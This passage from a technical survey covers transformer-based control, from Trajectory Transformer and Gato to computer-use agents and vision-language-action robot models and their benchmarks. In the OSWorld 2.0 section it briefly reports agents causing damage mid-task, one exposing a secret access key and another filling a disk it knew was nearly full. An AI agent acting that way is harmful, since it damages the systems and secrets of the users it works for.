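
Trajectory Transformer predicts how the world will change as well as what the player will do. Janner and colleagues turn every number in a recording into a token by sorting it into a bin. A body with 17 state values and 6 motor commands needs 24 tokens per step, including one for the reward, plus a 25th for the reward-to-go. The reward-to-go is the total reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less. The transformer is small, with four layers, and learns to predict these tokens in order.

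To choose an action, Janner and colleagues' program uses beam search, a technique from text generation. It starts from the current state, generates several possible continuations, keeps the few with the highest predicted reward, extends each of those, and repeats. Text generators usually keep the most probable sequences instead. The body carries out the first action of the best plan, and the search starts again from the new state. Because the possible actions come from the model's own predictions, they tend to resemble recorded ones, which makes the search less likely to choose a plan that looks good only because of an error in the model. The search can still choose a plan that depends on luck, because it selects among predicted responses of the world as well as among actions.

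The system averaged 78.9 on the nine Gym datasets when each bin held an equal share of the data, about level with CQL's 77.6. Its average fell to 72.6 with bins of equal width, mostly because of one dataset in which a running figure's velocities covered a very wide range. Equal-width bins were too coarse for that dataset, and the system scored 40.8 on it, compared with 95.0 when the bins held equal shares of the data.

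The predictions were more impressive than the scores. Janner and colleagues had the model predict 100 steps of a simulated humanoid's movement, and the result looked the same as a real run. An older kind of model, which predicts one step at a time, drifted into physically implausible positions. A version of the transformer given only the previous step did about as well when that step included the whole state, so longer memory wasn't the reason for the difference.

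This approach also needed a second method to do stitching well. On AntMaze, Janner and colleagues replaced the model's own estimates of future reward with values from implicit Q-learning, and the average score rose to 84.0, well above the 63.2 that implicit Q-learning achieved alone. They suggest that combining their idea with dynamic programming in this way may be the most practical version of it. The main problem for a real robot was speed, because choosing one action could take several seconds and many robots need dozens of commands per second.

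Later researchers kept parts of the design. *Offline Trajectory Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, uses one transformer to predict states and another to predict rewards. It makes small random changes to recorded actions and uses beam search to keep the altered sequences with the highest predicted reward.

### One network for 604 tasks

Reed and colleagues trained Gato mostly on recordings of specialist reinforcement learning agents, and kept only episodes that earned at least 80% of the expert's return. Gato doesn't use search, and its main training doesn't include a requested return. The prompt, typically the beginning of a successful demonstration, indicates the task. The network has 1.2 billion parameters, a size DeepMind chose so that it could control a robot arm in real time. About 85% of its training samples came from control tasks, and the rest from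 text and images.

Gato scored above half of the expert's level on more than 450 of 604 tasks, or about three quarters, on a scale where 0 is random play. Half of an expert's score can still mean poor play. Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games. Reed and colleagues also trained a network of the same size on 51 Atari games alone, and it matched or beat the average human on 44. Training one network on so many tasks thus seems to have hurt its performance, though Reed and colleagues thought that a larger network might avoid this.

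In one test, Gato used a real robot arm to stack blocks with shapes that were not in its training data. It succeeded 24.5% of the time on one group of shapes and 66.5% on another, compared with 23% and 66% for a model trained only on stacking. So training on other tasks as well made little difference here.

To test more directly whether training on other tasks helps, Reed and colleagues held back four tasks. They pretrained smaller versions of Gato on different data, then trained each on a few demonstrations of a held-back task. Pretraining on everything else worked best for swinging up a pole on a cart and for an assembly task, followed by pretraining on similar tasks only. For a game of collecting apples in a 3D maze, similar tasks were enough. For Atari boxing, a network with no pretraining seemed to do best.

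The evidence from one robot test looks much stronger. The arm had only stacked red blocks on blue ones, and now had to stack blue on green. After 500 demonstrations, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes to collect, Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A model trained from scratch on the new demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts. But Gato had already trained on thousands of recordings of the same arm stacking blocks, and Reed and colleagues found that adding simulated demonstrations of the new task also helped. The result is good evidence for pretraining on the same robot, but it doesn't show whether training on Atari or captions made any difference.

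For its next model in this line, DeepMind kept the idea of one network for many robots but dropped the aim of having the same network play games and hold conversations. *RoboCat* (2023) describes a transformer with the same number of layers and the same internal dimensions as Gato, trained on 240 manipulation tasks with simulated and real robot arms. After adapting to a new task with 100 to 1,000 demonstrations, the model could generate more recordings for its own next round of training.

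### From ACT-1 to computer-use agents

Adept's announcement *ACT-1* (September 2022) describes a large transformer connected to a Chrome browser extension. The model's actions were clicks, keystrokes and scrolling. The extension gave it a specially prepared version of the page, and the model chose among the buttons, fields and other elements on it. This was easier than working from a picture of the screen because the model didn't have to locate the buttons. In one demonstration, a single sentence replaced ten or more clicks in Salesforce, a program for managing customers. Other demonstrations involved a spreadsheet and tasks that needed several programs.

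The announcement contains no success rates, so we can't tell how often the model failed at such tasks. Adept had also sped up the videos and acknowledged that the model needed to be faster. ACT-1 therefore showed little more than that a transformer could do these things at least once.

Measurement improved in April 2024, when the research group XLANG Lab released OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on real operating systems. According to LLM Stats' *OSWorld Screenshot-only*, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% when it saw only images of the screen. In 2025 OpenAI introduced its Computer-Using Agent, which *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) presents as part of a shift towards controlling computers from the pixels on the screen.

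Computer control has since become a standard ability of general models. Google moved it from a separate Gemini 2.5 model into Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 78.4% on OSWorld, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% on a revised version of the test, and the highest score of any system was 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

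Those tasks are short, however. A person needs about two minutes for a typical one. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 new tasks with a median of about 1.6 hours. In one of them, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads a guide, finds receipts in an email account and charges in a bank account, recovers an employee's details from an old report, and reacts to a new email that changes the task. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, which allows two different scores:

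$$\text{partial}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i,\qquad \text{full}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{s_i=1\}$$

Here s_i is the share of the available credit that the agent earned on task i. If an agent earns 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0 on four tasks, its partial score is 60%, but it has fully completed only 25% of them. The difference is large in practice:

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Partial score | Approximate cost per task |
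|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2 |

Somebody who wants an expense claim filed needs the full-completion score, but published rankings don't always use it. Steel's *OSWorld 2.0* page ranks models by partial score, and notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had no published full-completion score. Some papers also leave out tasks. *RSIAgent* (2026), for instance, reports results on only 82 of the 108 tasks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with scores on the full set.

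These figures date from June 2026, and newer models probably do better. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports gains for a model that OpenAI released in November, but on a different test of professional work, so we can't convert them into an OSWorld 2.0 score. Some evidence suggests that long tasks remain difficult. *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) describes a benchmark from late November that still showed significant gaps between agents and people across computers, phones and the web.

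In the OSWorld 2.0 tests, agents forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. Such mistakes are now a bigger problem than clicking the wrong button. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort noticing and repairing its own errors. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of the plotted models completed any that take more than 163 minutes. This is roughly what we'd expect if small errors add up and agents seldom correct them, though the longer tasks may also be harder in other ways.

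Agents also caused damage that an ordinary score would not measure. One uploaded a project successfully but exposed a secret access key in one of the project's files. Another detected that about 398 megabytes of disk space were left and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, which filled the disk.

Today's agents also rely less on the graphical interface than ACT-1 did. When a program accepts written commands, a language model often doesn't need to point and click as a person would. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, direct requests to software and file operations, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between those methods and the graphical interface.

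### Which systems tested transfer from text?

Of the four systems, only Gato came with a test of whether learning from text helped with action. Reed and colleagues tried several smaller versions on the held-back tasks, including one that had learned from text and images but no control data. This training didn't help with the pole on a cart or with boxing, and on the assembly task it was worse than starting from scratch. It did help in the apple game, possibly because the game's images look fairly natural and the model had practised describing pictures. Because the test didn't separate text from images, that gain may not have come from the text.

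Chen et al. and Janner et al. trained their transformers only on recordings of behaviour. Other researchers later ran the Wikipedia experiments with Decision Transformer. Adept's announcement includes no comparison with a model that hadn't learned from text. Its demonstrations and the scores of today's computer-use agents are relevant to a separate claim, that a text model can operate existing tools. These agents surely depend on their text training, since they have to read instructions, emails and web pages. But OSWorld 2.0 can't measure how much they depend on it, because all the models in its tests had that training.

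## How is a language model turned into a robot controller?

By 2022, researchers at Google had language models that could explain how to clean up a spill, and robots that could carry out short skills such as finding a sponge or picking it up. The easiest way to combine them was to leave both unchanged and use the language model to choose the robot's next skill. Later designs merged the two, until a single network took in the instruction and produced the movement.

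### Choosing from a list of skills

If someone mentions a spilled drink, a language model may suggest a vacuum cleaner even though the robot has none. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, avoided this with a system called SayCan. Its language model doesn't write freely. A program takes each skill on a fixed list and reads off the probability that the model gives to its description as the next step. A second network estimates from the camera image how likely the robot is to succeed at that skill right now. The program multiplies the two numbers:

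$$\text{score}(\text{skill})=p(\text{description}\mid\text{instruction, steps so far})\times p(\text{success}\mid\text{current scene})$$

Suppose the language model gives "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3, but there is no sponge in view. The chances of success might be 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying each pair gives scores of 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. The program adds that step to the prompt and scores the whole list again, repeating until "done" has the highest score.

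Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a copy of an office kitchen. It chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of them, and the robot completed 74%. In the real kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the estimates of success, correct plans fell from 84% to 67%, and on the 11 instructions that depended most on the robot's current situation they fell from 64% to 18%. When the researchers bypassed the language model and gave the whole instruction directly to the network that carried out the skills, the robot completed none of the 101. Replacing PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, with the smaller FLAN lowered completion from 74% to 61%, so the better language model improved the robot's performance without any change to its movements.

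SayCan's language model couldn't see the kitchen, though, so the scene affected the choice only through the estimates of success. In *PaLM-E*, Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023) gave the language model images directly. Their system converts camera images and readings of the robot's state into vectors like those that stand for words, and places them among the words of the prompt. According to the survey *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2023), training on web text, pictures and robot tasks together gave better results than training on single tasks.

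PaLM-E still writes text, and separate controllers carry out each short step. Even a correct plan fails if the controller can't carry out its steps. After Ahn and colleagues added skills for opening and closing drawers to SayCan, it planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them.

### From RT-1 to RT-2

RT-1 replaced the separate skills with one transformer that outputs movements as discrete bins. It has only 35 million parameters and learned from about 130,000 demonstrations, recorded with 13 robots in an office kitchen over 17 months. It used pretrained encoders for the camera images and the instruction, but it wasn't built on a large model trained on web data. It completed 92% of familiar instructions, but only 32% on average when the objects, backgrounds or surroundings were new.

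Brohan and colleagues built RT-2 from a vision-language model, which takes images and text and writes text. They tried two such models, PaLI-X and a 12-billion-parameter version of PaLM-E. RT-2's output for one movement is a string of eight numbers: one to end the episode, three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. PaLI-X already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, so they used those. PaLM-E did not, so they reassigned its 256 least used tokens to represent the numbers. When the prompt asks for a movement, the program blocks all other tokens so that the output is one the robot can carry out.

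The training mixed robot recordings with the original web data, so that the model would not forget what it had learned from the web. Robot recordings made up about half of the mixture for PaLI-X and two thirds for PaLM-E. Brohan and colleagues called the result a vision-language-action model (VLA), and the name now covers the whole family. They compared it with RT-1 on the same robot data, with these success rates in per cent:

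| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 from PaLI-X (55B) | RT-2 from PaLM-E (12B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar instructions | 92 | 91 | 93 |
| New objects, easier | 31 | 70 | 84 |
| New objects, harder | 43 | 62 | 76 |
| New objects, backgrounds and surroundings, average | 32 | 62 | 62 |
| New instructions with symbols | 16 | 82 | 36 |
| New instructions that need reasoning | 16 | 46 | 43 |
| New instructions about people | 20 | 53 | 43 |
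| All new instructions, average | 17 | 60 | 40 |

The new instructions included "push coke can on top of heart", "pick a healthy drink" and "move coke can to person with glasses". The robot data contained no such instructions, so RT-2 must have learned the meaning of a heart symbol or a healthy drink elsewhere. This is the clearest early evidence that web knowledge helps a robot.

The results for new objects are harder to interpret, because RT-2 is also hundreds of times larger than RT-1. Brohan and colleagues therefore trained a 5-billion-parameter version of PaLI-X from random weights on the robot data alone. It averaged 9% in the new situations, compared with 44% for the same network with pretraining, so size alone clearly didn't help. It also did far worse than RT-1, which averaged 32%. The network was probably too large for the amount of robot data, and unlike RT-1 it had no pretrained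 encoders. The test also removed pretraining on pictures and text together, so it doesn't separate their effects. Another comparison used VC-1, a network pretrained on images, to supply visual features to an RT-1-style policy. This policy averaged only 10% in new situations, but it also did much worse than RT-1 on familiar instructions (63%). Its low score in new situations might therefore reflect the lack of pretraining on text or some other problem. Pretraining also complicates the results for the PaLM-E version, because it included robot images similar to some of those in the tests, though without any movements.

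RT-2 learned its movements only from robot demonstrations, while web data helped it choose which object to move and where. It could pick up a rock when asked for an improvised hammer, because its robot data included picking things up, but it did badly at wiping, folding a towel, using tools and grasping objects by the handle. In one test it found the right pen and pushed it, and the pen rolled off the table.

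RT-2 was also impractical for most laboratories. The largest version ran on a cluster of Google's own chips, and the robot connected to it over a network. OpenVLA (2024) made the approach widely available. It has 7 billion parameters, its weights are free to download, and it produces about six actions a second on one consumer graphics card. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reports that OpenVLA outperformed a 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2.

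### Why binned tokens are too slow for fast hands

The 5-billion-parameter RT-2 produced about five actions a second. Each action contained eight numbers, so at one token per number the model generated about 40 tokens a second. A two-armed robot that takes 50 commands a second, with 14 values in each, needs 700 tokens a second.

Bins are also too coarse to show the small changes between frequent commands. Suppose a joint with a range from −1 to 1 moves 0.1 in a second. At 50 commands a second, each command differs from the last by 0.002, but a bin is about 0.0078 wide. Roughly four commands in a row get the same token, so a model that just repeats the last token is right about three times out of four. A slower recording rate would make the tokens more informative, but the robot would react too slowly to catch something that slips.

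FAST (2025) keeps the tokens but compresses the movement first. It uses the discrete cosine transform, a method also used to compress photographs, which rewrites a run of N commands as a mixture of slow and fast waves:

$$c_k=s_k\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x_n\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k(2n+1)}{2N}\right),\qquad s_0=\sqrt{1/N},\quad s_k=\sqrt{2/N}\ \text{for } k>0$$

Here x_n is a command and c_k is the strength of wave k. The four commands 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 become 0.500, −0.223, 0 and −0.016. If we drop the last two and convert back, we get about 0.104, 0.190, 0.310 and 0.396, so two numbers replace four with an error of at most about 0.01. The compression is much greater for longer runs, because fast waves contribute little to smooth movements. Kadam and Parsa report that this let token-based models match those that generate continuous movements, with training up to five times faster.

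FAST shortens the sequence, but the model still has to generate the tokens one at a time. The other solution is to stop representing movements as tokens and produce the whole action chunk in parallel.

### From noise to a movement

π0 (2024), from the company Physical Intelligence, adds a second set of weights to a vision-language model. This part, called the action expert, can attend to the vision-language model's tokens at every layer. It outputs continuous numbers by flow matching.

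To train it, the researchers take a recorded chunk of movements A and a set of random numbers ε of the same size, and blend them. In the notation of Yang, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *HWAM*, whose model uses the same technique, the blend and the training target are

$$A_\tau=(1-\tau)A+\tau\varepsilon,\qquad u=\varepsilon-A$$

where τ is the share of noise, from 0 to 1. The network receives the blend, the value of τ and the context (images, the instruction and the robot's state), and has to predict u, the direction from the movement to the noise. The loss is the squared error:

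$$\text{loss}=\left\lVert v_\theta(A_\tau,\tau,\text{context})-(\varepsilon-A)\right\rVert^2$$

In use, no recorded movement exists. The program starts from pure noise at τ = 1 and goes backwards along the predicted direction in n small steps:

$$A\leftarrow A-\frac{1}{n}\,v_\theta(A,\tau,\text{context}),\qquad \tau\leftarrow\tau-\frac1n$$

One large step would be faster, but it would bring back the averaging problem. In the obstacle example, suppose the demonstrations are split evenly between left (−1) and right (+1), and the random starting value is 0.5. At τ = 1 the input is all noise, so it contains no information about which side to choose. The best prediction is therefore the noise minus the average movement, 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. A single full step subtracts this prediction from the starting value and ends at 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, in the middle of the obstacle.

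With five steps, a perfectly trained network would take the value from 0.50 to 0.40, 0.33, 0.34, 0.60 and finally 1.00. The first step still moves the value toward the middle. But as the noise shrinks, a positive value becomes better evidence that the movement belongs on the right, so the network's predictions shift to the right. A value that started at −0.5 would end at −1.

A real chunk contains hundreds of numbers, and the network refines them all together, so a longer chunk doesn't need more steps. Kadam and Parsa report that π0 takes 73 milliseconds per chunk on a consumer graphics card, which is fast enough for its 50 commands a second.

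The improvement may not come from using continuous numbers. Yi and colleagues found that bins did about as well as continuous values when both used step-by-step refinement, so the gain may come from predicting in parallel and then refining. OpenVLA-OFT instead predicts the whole chunk in a single pass without noise, which made OpenVLA 26 times faster. Kadam and Parsa recommend this approach mainly for training on a narrow set of tasks. Such a model gives only one answer, which is less of a problem when all the demonstrations show the task done in the same way.

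Flow matching also created a problem. The action expert starts with random weights, and correcting its errors during training also changes the vision-language model, which can damage what that model learned from the web. A method called knowledge insulation blocks these changes. The vision-language model instead learns to predict discrete action tokens, while the action expert learns the continuous movement. The action expert controls the robot, so the tokens are used only in training.

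### The designs of 2025 and 2026

π0.5 (April 2025) writes a short subtask in words before it generates a movement. RT-2 had a small forerunner of this. After a little extra training, it could answer the instruction "Bring me a drink" with the plan "pick 7up can", followed by the action tokens. Physical Intelligence built the same idea into π0.5's ordinary operation, and the robot cleaned homes that were not in its training data.

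π0.7 (April 2026) takes more than an instruction as input. A small video-like model supplies pictures of what the scene should look like after the next stage, and labels describe the quality of each training episode. The labels let the model learn from failed or clumsy attempts without copying them, much as Decision Transformer used the return-to-go. Physical Intelligence reports that π0.7 folded laundry on a type of robot for which it had no laundry demonstrations.

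NVIDIA's GR00T models, mainly for humanoid robots, divide the work between two modules. In GR00T N1 (March 2025), a vision-language model interprets the scene ten times a second and passes its internal features to a smaller action module, which produces 120 commands a second. The action module generates 16 commands at a time in about 64 milliseconds, and the robot takes 133 milliseconds to carry them out, so the next 16 can be ready in time.

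Later versions of N1 changed how much of the vision-language model is trained. NVIDIA froze it in N1.5 and reported that the robot then followed 93.3% of instructions on one set of tasks, compared with 46.6% for N1. In N1.6, NVIDIA unfroze the top four layers. N1.7 has 3 billion parameters and represents movements relative to the hand's current position, which lets it learn from videos of human hands as well as from robots. Only N1 has a paper. The figures for its successors come from release notes, which list several other changes made at the same time.

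Google's first Gemini Robotics model, from March 2025, runs its large network in a data centre and a small decoder on the robot. The robot takes about 250 milliseconds to act on a camera image, but it receives 50 commands a second because each output contains commands for a stretch of time. Google released a separate planner with it, Gemini Robotics-ER. Buntz (2025), in *Google brings Gemini 2.0's multimodal capabilities to robotics*, describes a demonstration in which the planner worked out how to grasp a mug by its handle and another controller ran the motors. Gemini Robotics 1.5 (October 2025) alternates between reasoning in words and moving, and Google trained it on several kinds of robot, including a humanoid. It is the newest Gemini model in Kadam and Parsa's survey, which runs to October 2026 but leaves out systems whose makers haven't published their methods.

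In GR00T N1, the slow module passes the fast one rows of numbers that a person can't read. Other two-part systems pass words. Hi Robot, for example, turns an open-ended request, or a correction that someone makes while the robot is working, into short instructions for π0. SayCan is similar, but its planner chooses from a list of skills, whereas π0 is a general policy that tries to follow whatever the planner writes. A plan in words is easier to inspect, but it can't specify exactly how hard to grip or at what angle. Passing words also lets designers train or replace the planner separately, whereas NVIDIA trains N1's two modules together.

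Humanoids usually need another layer of control. Yang and colleagues describe a robot whose policy commands a hand movement while a faster controller keeps the body balanced. If the controller shifts the trunk to avoid a fall, the hand may miss its target even though the command was reasonable. Their own model therefore predicts both the command and the position the body will actually reach.

### Learning from video instead of text

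VLAs get most of their general knowledge from pictures paired with text. Text can tell a robot that a sponge absorbs water, but a caption rarely describes how a sponge bends when fingers close on it. For physical knowledge of that kind, a VLA depends largely on robot recordings, which are scarce. A world action model starts from a network that has learned to predict video. In simplified form, the two kinds of model learn

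$$\text{VLA: } p(A\mid o,\ell)\qquad\qquad \text{world action model: } p(O_{\text{future}},A\mid o,\ell)$$

where o is what the robot observes now, ℓ is the instruction, A is the action chunk and O_future is the video to come.

An early version, UniPi, generated a video of the task being done, and a second network then worked out which movements would produce it. Newer models predict the video and the movements together. DreamZero (2026) adapts a video generator with 14 billion parameters. After each chunk of predictions, it replaces the predicted frames with real ones from the camera, so that mistakes in the generated video don't build up. Generating video is slow, so DreamZero's developers had to make the system 38 times faster to reach seven updates a second.

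According to its developers, DreamZero made more than twice the average task progress of leading VLAs on unfamiliar tasks and in unfamiliar places. They also adapted it to a new robot with 30 minutes of unstructured practice data. This is the strongest result for video pretraining in Kadam and Parsa's survey. But DreamZero is also larger than most recent VLAs, which have 3 to 7 billion parameters, and has a different design, so we can't attribute the whole gap to video pretraining.

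A robot may not need to predict video while it works. Yang and colleagues train one network on three tasks: predicting movements from the current view, predicting video from movements, and working out movements from video. They use only the first on the robot. In a test of picking up candy, their humanoid succeeded 70.6% of the time, compared with 43.3% for Fast-WAM, an earlier model that also learns from video but doesn't predict it in use. Any benefit these models get from video comes from what they learn in training. The comparison doesn't show whether video is better than text, because both models learned from video.

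Some VLAs now use this idea too. *From Foundation to Application* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents LingBot-VLA 2.0, which starts from a vision-language model but must also predict features of the future scene, including depth. π0.7's pictures of the next stage serve a similar purpose. Conversely, UniWAM, a world action model, adds a reasoning module because video generators are weak at following and interpreting language.

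### How much does the language pretraining contribute?

Web data seems to help robots mostly with recognizing objects. Physical Intelligence tested this by leaving web examples out of π0.5's training. Kadam and Parsa report that the robot then had more trouble with objects that weren't in its robot data, but the effect on its overall success was not statistically significant. Data from other robots and other places mattered much more in unfamiliar homes. The result fits what Brohan and colleagues found with RT-2. However, the experiment is a weaker test of pretraining, because π0.5 started from a vision-language model that had already learned from web text and images.

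There is also evidence that language gets in the way when it comes too early. A demonstration may contain hundreds of images and movements but only one instruction. If the training scenes always show a cup in the same place when the instruction is to pick up a cup, the action expert can lower its loss by using the picture and ignoring the words. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, deal with this by splitting the problem:

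$$\pi(a\mid v,\ell)\propto \pi^{p}(a\mid v)\cdot L(\ell\mid v,a)$$

The first factor is how plausible movement a is in view v, whatever the instruction. The second is how well the instruction ℓ fits that movement. With a cup and a spoon on the table, the first factor is higher for reaching towards either object than for reaching into empty space. If the person asked for the spoon, the second factor is higher for reaching towards the spoon than towards the cup.

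In practice, Xu and colleagues first train the action expert without any instructions, on half of the data. They then add layers that can read the instruction and train on all of it. They tested simulated picking and placing with and without this first stage, while the vision-language model kept learning. The success rates in per cent were:

| Test | Without the first stage | With it |
|---|---|---|
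| Familiar objects | 88 | 98 |
| New objects | 56 | 84 |
| New containers | 66 | 92 |
| New objects and surroundings | 34 | 58 |

Training the robot to move before training it on instructions helped it follow them, especially when the objects or containers were new. Without that first stage, blocking adjustments to the vision-language model, as in knowledge insulation, was much less effective, scoring 58% on new objects and 40% on new containers.

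This result concerns the order of training. It doesn't show that a robot can do without language pretraining, because the action expert in the first stage still received visual features from Qwen3-VL, a model that learned to see partly through text. To measure what text adds, researchers would have to train the same action expert on the same robot data, once with visual features from a vision-language model, once with features from a video model that had never seen captions, and once with features from a network with random weights. The video model couldn't be a generator that people steer with written prompts. Neither RT-2's comparison with random weights nor DreamZero's comparison with VLAs isolates the effect of text. There is good evidence that pretraining on pictures and text together helps a robot choose the right object, but much less evidence that text helps it move.

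## How well do these robots perform in places and tasks they were not trained on?

Developers of robot models usually report scores from LIBERO, a simulator with tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket or a bowl on a stove. Many models now succeed at these tasks more than 95% of the time. Their scores can fall sharply when an object, a camera or the instruction differs from those in training, a change researchers call distribution shift. Success rates are also low in tests on real robots, and in one test the best model completed about one attempt in six.

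### What a LIBERO score measures

A LIBERO task consists of an instruction, a scene, a set of objects, their starting positions and a rule for success. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks differ from the training tasks only in the starting positions, and so slightly that a person can hardly see the difference. A model can therefore score well by repeating a memorised movement.

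Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 after changing the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instructions, the task or the background, with 50 attempts per task. Moving the objects or slightly altering the task cut success from above 90% to nearly zero. π0.5 did best, succeeding in 38% of attempts on one group of tasks after the objects were moved, while the other two models scored 0. The failures also suggest memorisation. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still reached for its usual place and tried to grasp the missing bottle. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup.

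Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed seven things one at a time and tested ten models. These are the success rates, in per cent, for four of them (π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs compressed tokens):

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 | 85.5 |
| Outside camera moved | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 | 66.4 |
| Arm starts in another pose | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 | 24.8 |
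| Instruction reworded | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 | 63.3 |
| Different lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 | 73.0 |
| Different background | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 | 67.7 |
| Noisy images | 19.3 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 75.8 |
| Objects added or moved | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 | 70.3 |

Scores fell most when the camera angle or the robot's starting pose changed. OpenVLA-OFT has a second camera on the robot's wrist, which keeps the same view of the gripper when the outside camera moves. A version without the wrist camera scored only 16.8% in the camera-angle test. The last row combines two changes. Adding objects to the table hardly affected several of the models, but moving the target object did affect them.

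Newer models handle these changes much better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a model called ABot-M0 scored 96.75% on LIBERO, and that the same trained model scored 80.03% across all 10,030 variants in LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus for its own model, 2.1 points more than π0.5. However, LIBERO-Plus has been public since October 2025, so developers have had time to prepare for these specific changes.

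### Does the robot follow the instruction?

Rewording the instruction did comparatively little harm to OpenVLA-OFT, apparently because the model makes little use of the instruction. When Fei and colleagues left it blank, the success rate hardly changed on the group of tasks that involve different objects. They then asked for tomato sauce in a scene where the training instruction had been to pick up the alphabet soup, and success fell almost to zero because the robot tended to carry out the original task. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that strings of random letters produced nearly the same movement as the real instruction.

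A blank or meaningless instruction has no correct response, so a robot that does the usual thing isn't necessarily making a mistake. Fetching soup when asked for sauce is clearly a mistake, and it fits Xu and colleagues' explanation of how models learn to ignore instructions.

Models can learn to follow the instruction when the scene doesn't reveal the task. LIBERO includes a group of ten tasks that share one scene. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained models on these tasks and then tested them with reworded instructions, for 4,092 attempts in total. A slightly modified π0.5 succeeded 75.6% of the time, but only 2.9% of the time when its main language input received the instruction for a different task, so it was relying on the instruction.

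Rewording the instructions still caused many failures. The unmodified π0.5's success rate fell from 93.0% to 73.6%, and that of a smaller model, VLA-Adapter, fell from 98.2% to 46.8%. VLA-Adapter's language component processes the instruction and passes the result to the part that produces movements. When Yin and Zhang gave the robot a reworded instruction but replaced that result with the one from the original wording, success rose from 60% to 96%. Other tests showed that the model usually still identified the correct task from the new wording, so many of the failures arise when it turns the meaning into movement.

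*Correcting Where, Preserving How* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested robot models on LIBERO tasks with one element changed, for example by asking for a familiar object in a different familiar scene. Some of the tests used a new object. Across 16 such changes, with 50 attempts each, π0.5 succeeded 39.0% of the time, compared with 94.0% on the original tasks. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.6% to 14.0%, and GR00T N1.7 from 94.6% to 13.0%.

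Zhang and colleagues split success into two parts:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{reaches the right place})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{reaches the right place})$$

If a robot goes to the right object 40% of the time and then completes 95% of those attempts, its success rate is 0.40 × 0.95 = 38%. More practice at grasping would barely help it. Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that moves the hand near the correct object and then returns control to the unchanged model. This raised success by up to 56.8 percentage points in simulation, so the models could often handle objects they had failed to go to on their own. But a separate system has to give the program the position of every object, and finding the right object is a large part of the task.

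### Harder tests in simulation

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-GAUGE*, tested 12 models on 270 new scenes with 50 attempts at each. Some scenes follow the same patterns as LIBERO's training tasks but use new arrangements. Others contain kinds of objects, layouts, instructions or tasks that LIBERO's training data doesn't cover. The average success rates in per cent were:

| Main ability tested | All models, familiar patterns | All models, new patterns | π0.5, familiar patterns | π0.5, new patterns |
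|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | 45.0 | 8.3 | 71.3 | 49.1 |
| Understanding instructions | 33.2 | 7.2 | 67.0 | 42.7 |
| Everyday knowledge | 40.5 | 7.9 | 67.8 | 46.4 |
| Spatial relations | 16.0 | 8.4 | 47.9 | 47.1 |
| Choosing actions | 34.7 | 8.4 | 75.4 | 65.6 |
| Combining several skills | 28.1 | 2.8 | 55.4 | 22.0 |
| Average | 32.9 | 7.2 | 64.1 | 45.5 |

SimpleVLA-RL, whose developers reported 99.1% on LIBERO, scored 8.0% overall. Nine of the 12 models never succeeded at combining skills in new patterns. π0.5 did much better than the rest, although it has 3 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as each of the five largest models. Xiao and colleagues suggest that its varied training data may be one reason.

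The time limit lowers these scores. Each robot had only 1.1 times the average number of steps that a person needed, so a slow robot could fail even if it was doing the right thing. The limit can't explain the gap between familiar and new patterns unless the new patterns slowed the robots down more.

Xiao and colleagues also applied several disturbances at once, such as a moved camera, a larger target object and random errors in the arm's movements. On a scale where 100 means roughly no loss of performance, the models averaged 16.5 with disturbances of one type, 8.5 with two types and 2.9 with all three. The researchers had picked combinations that badly hurt the performance of two of the best models, so the scores reflect a stress test more than ordinary conditions.

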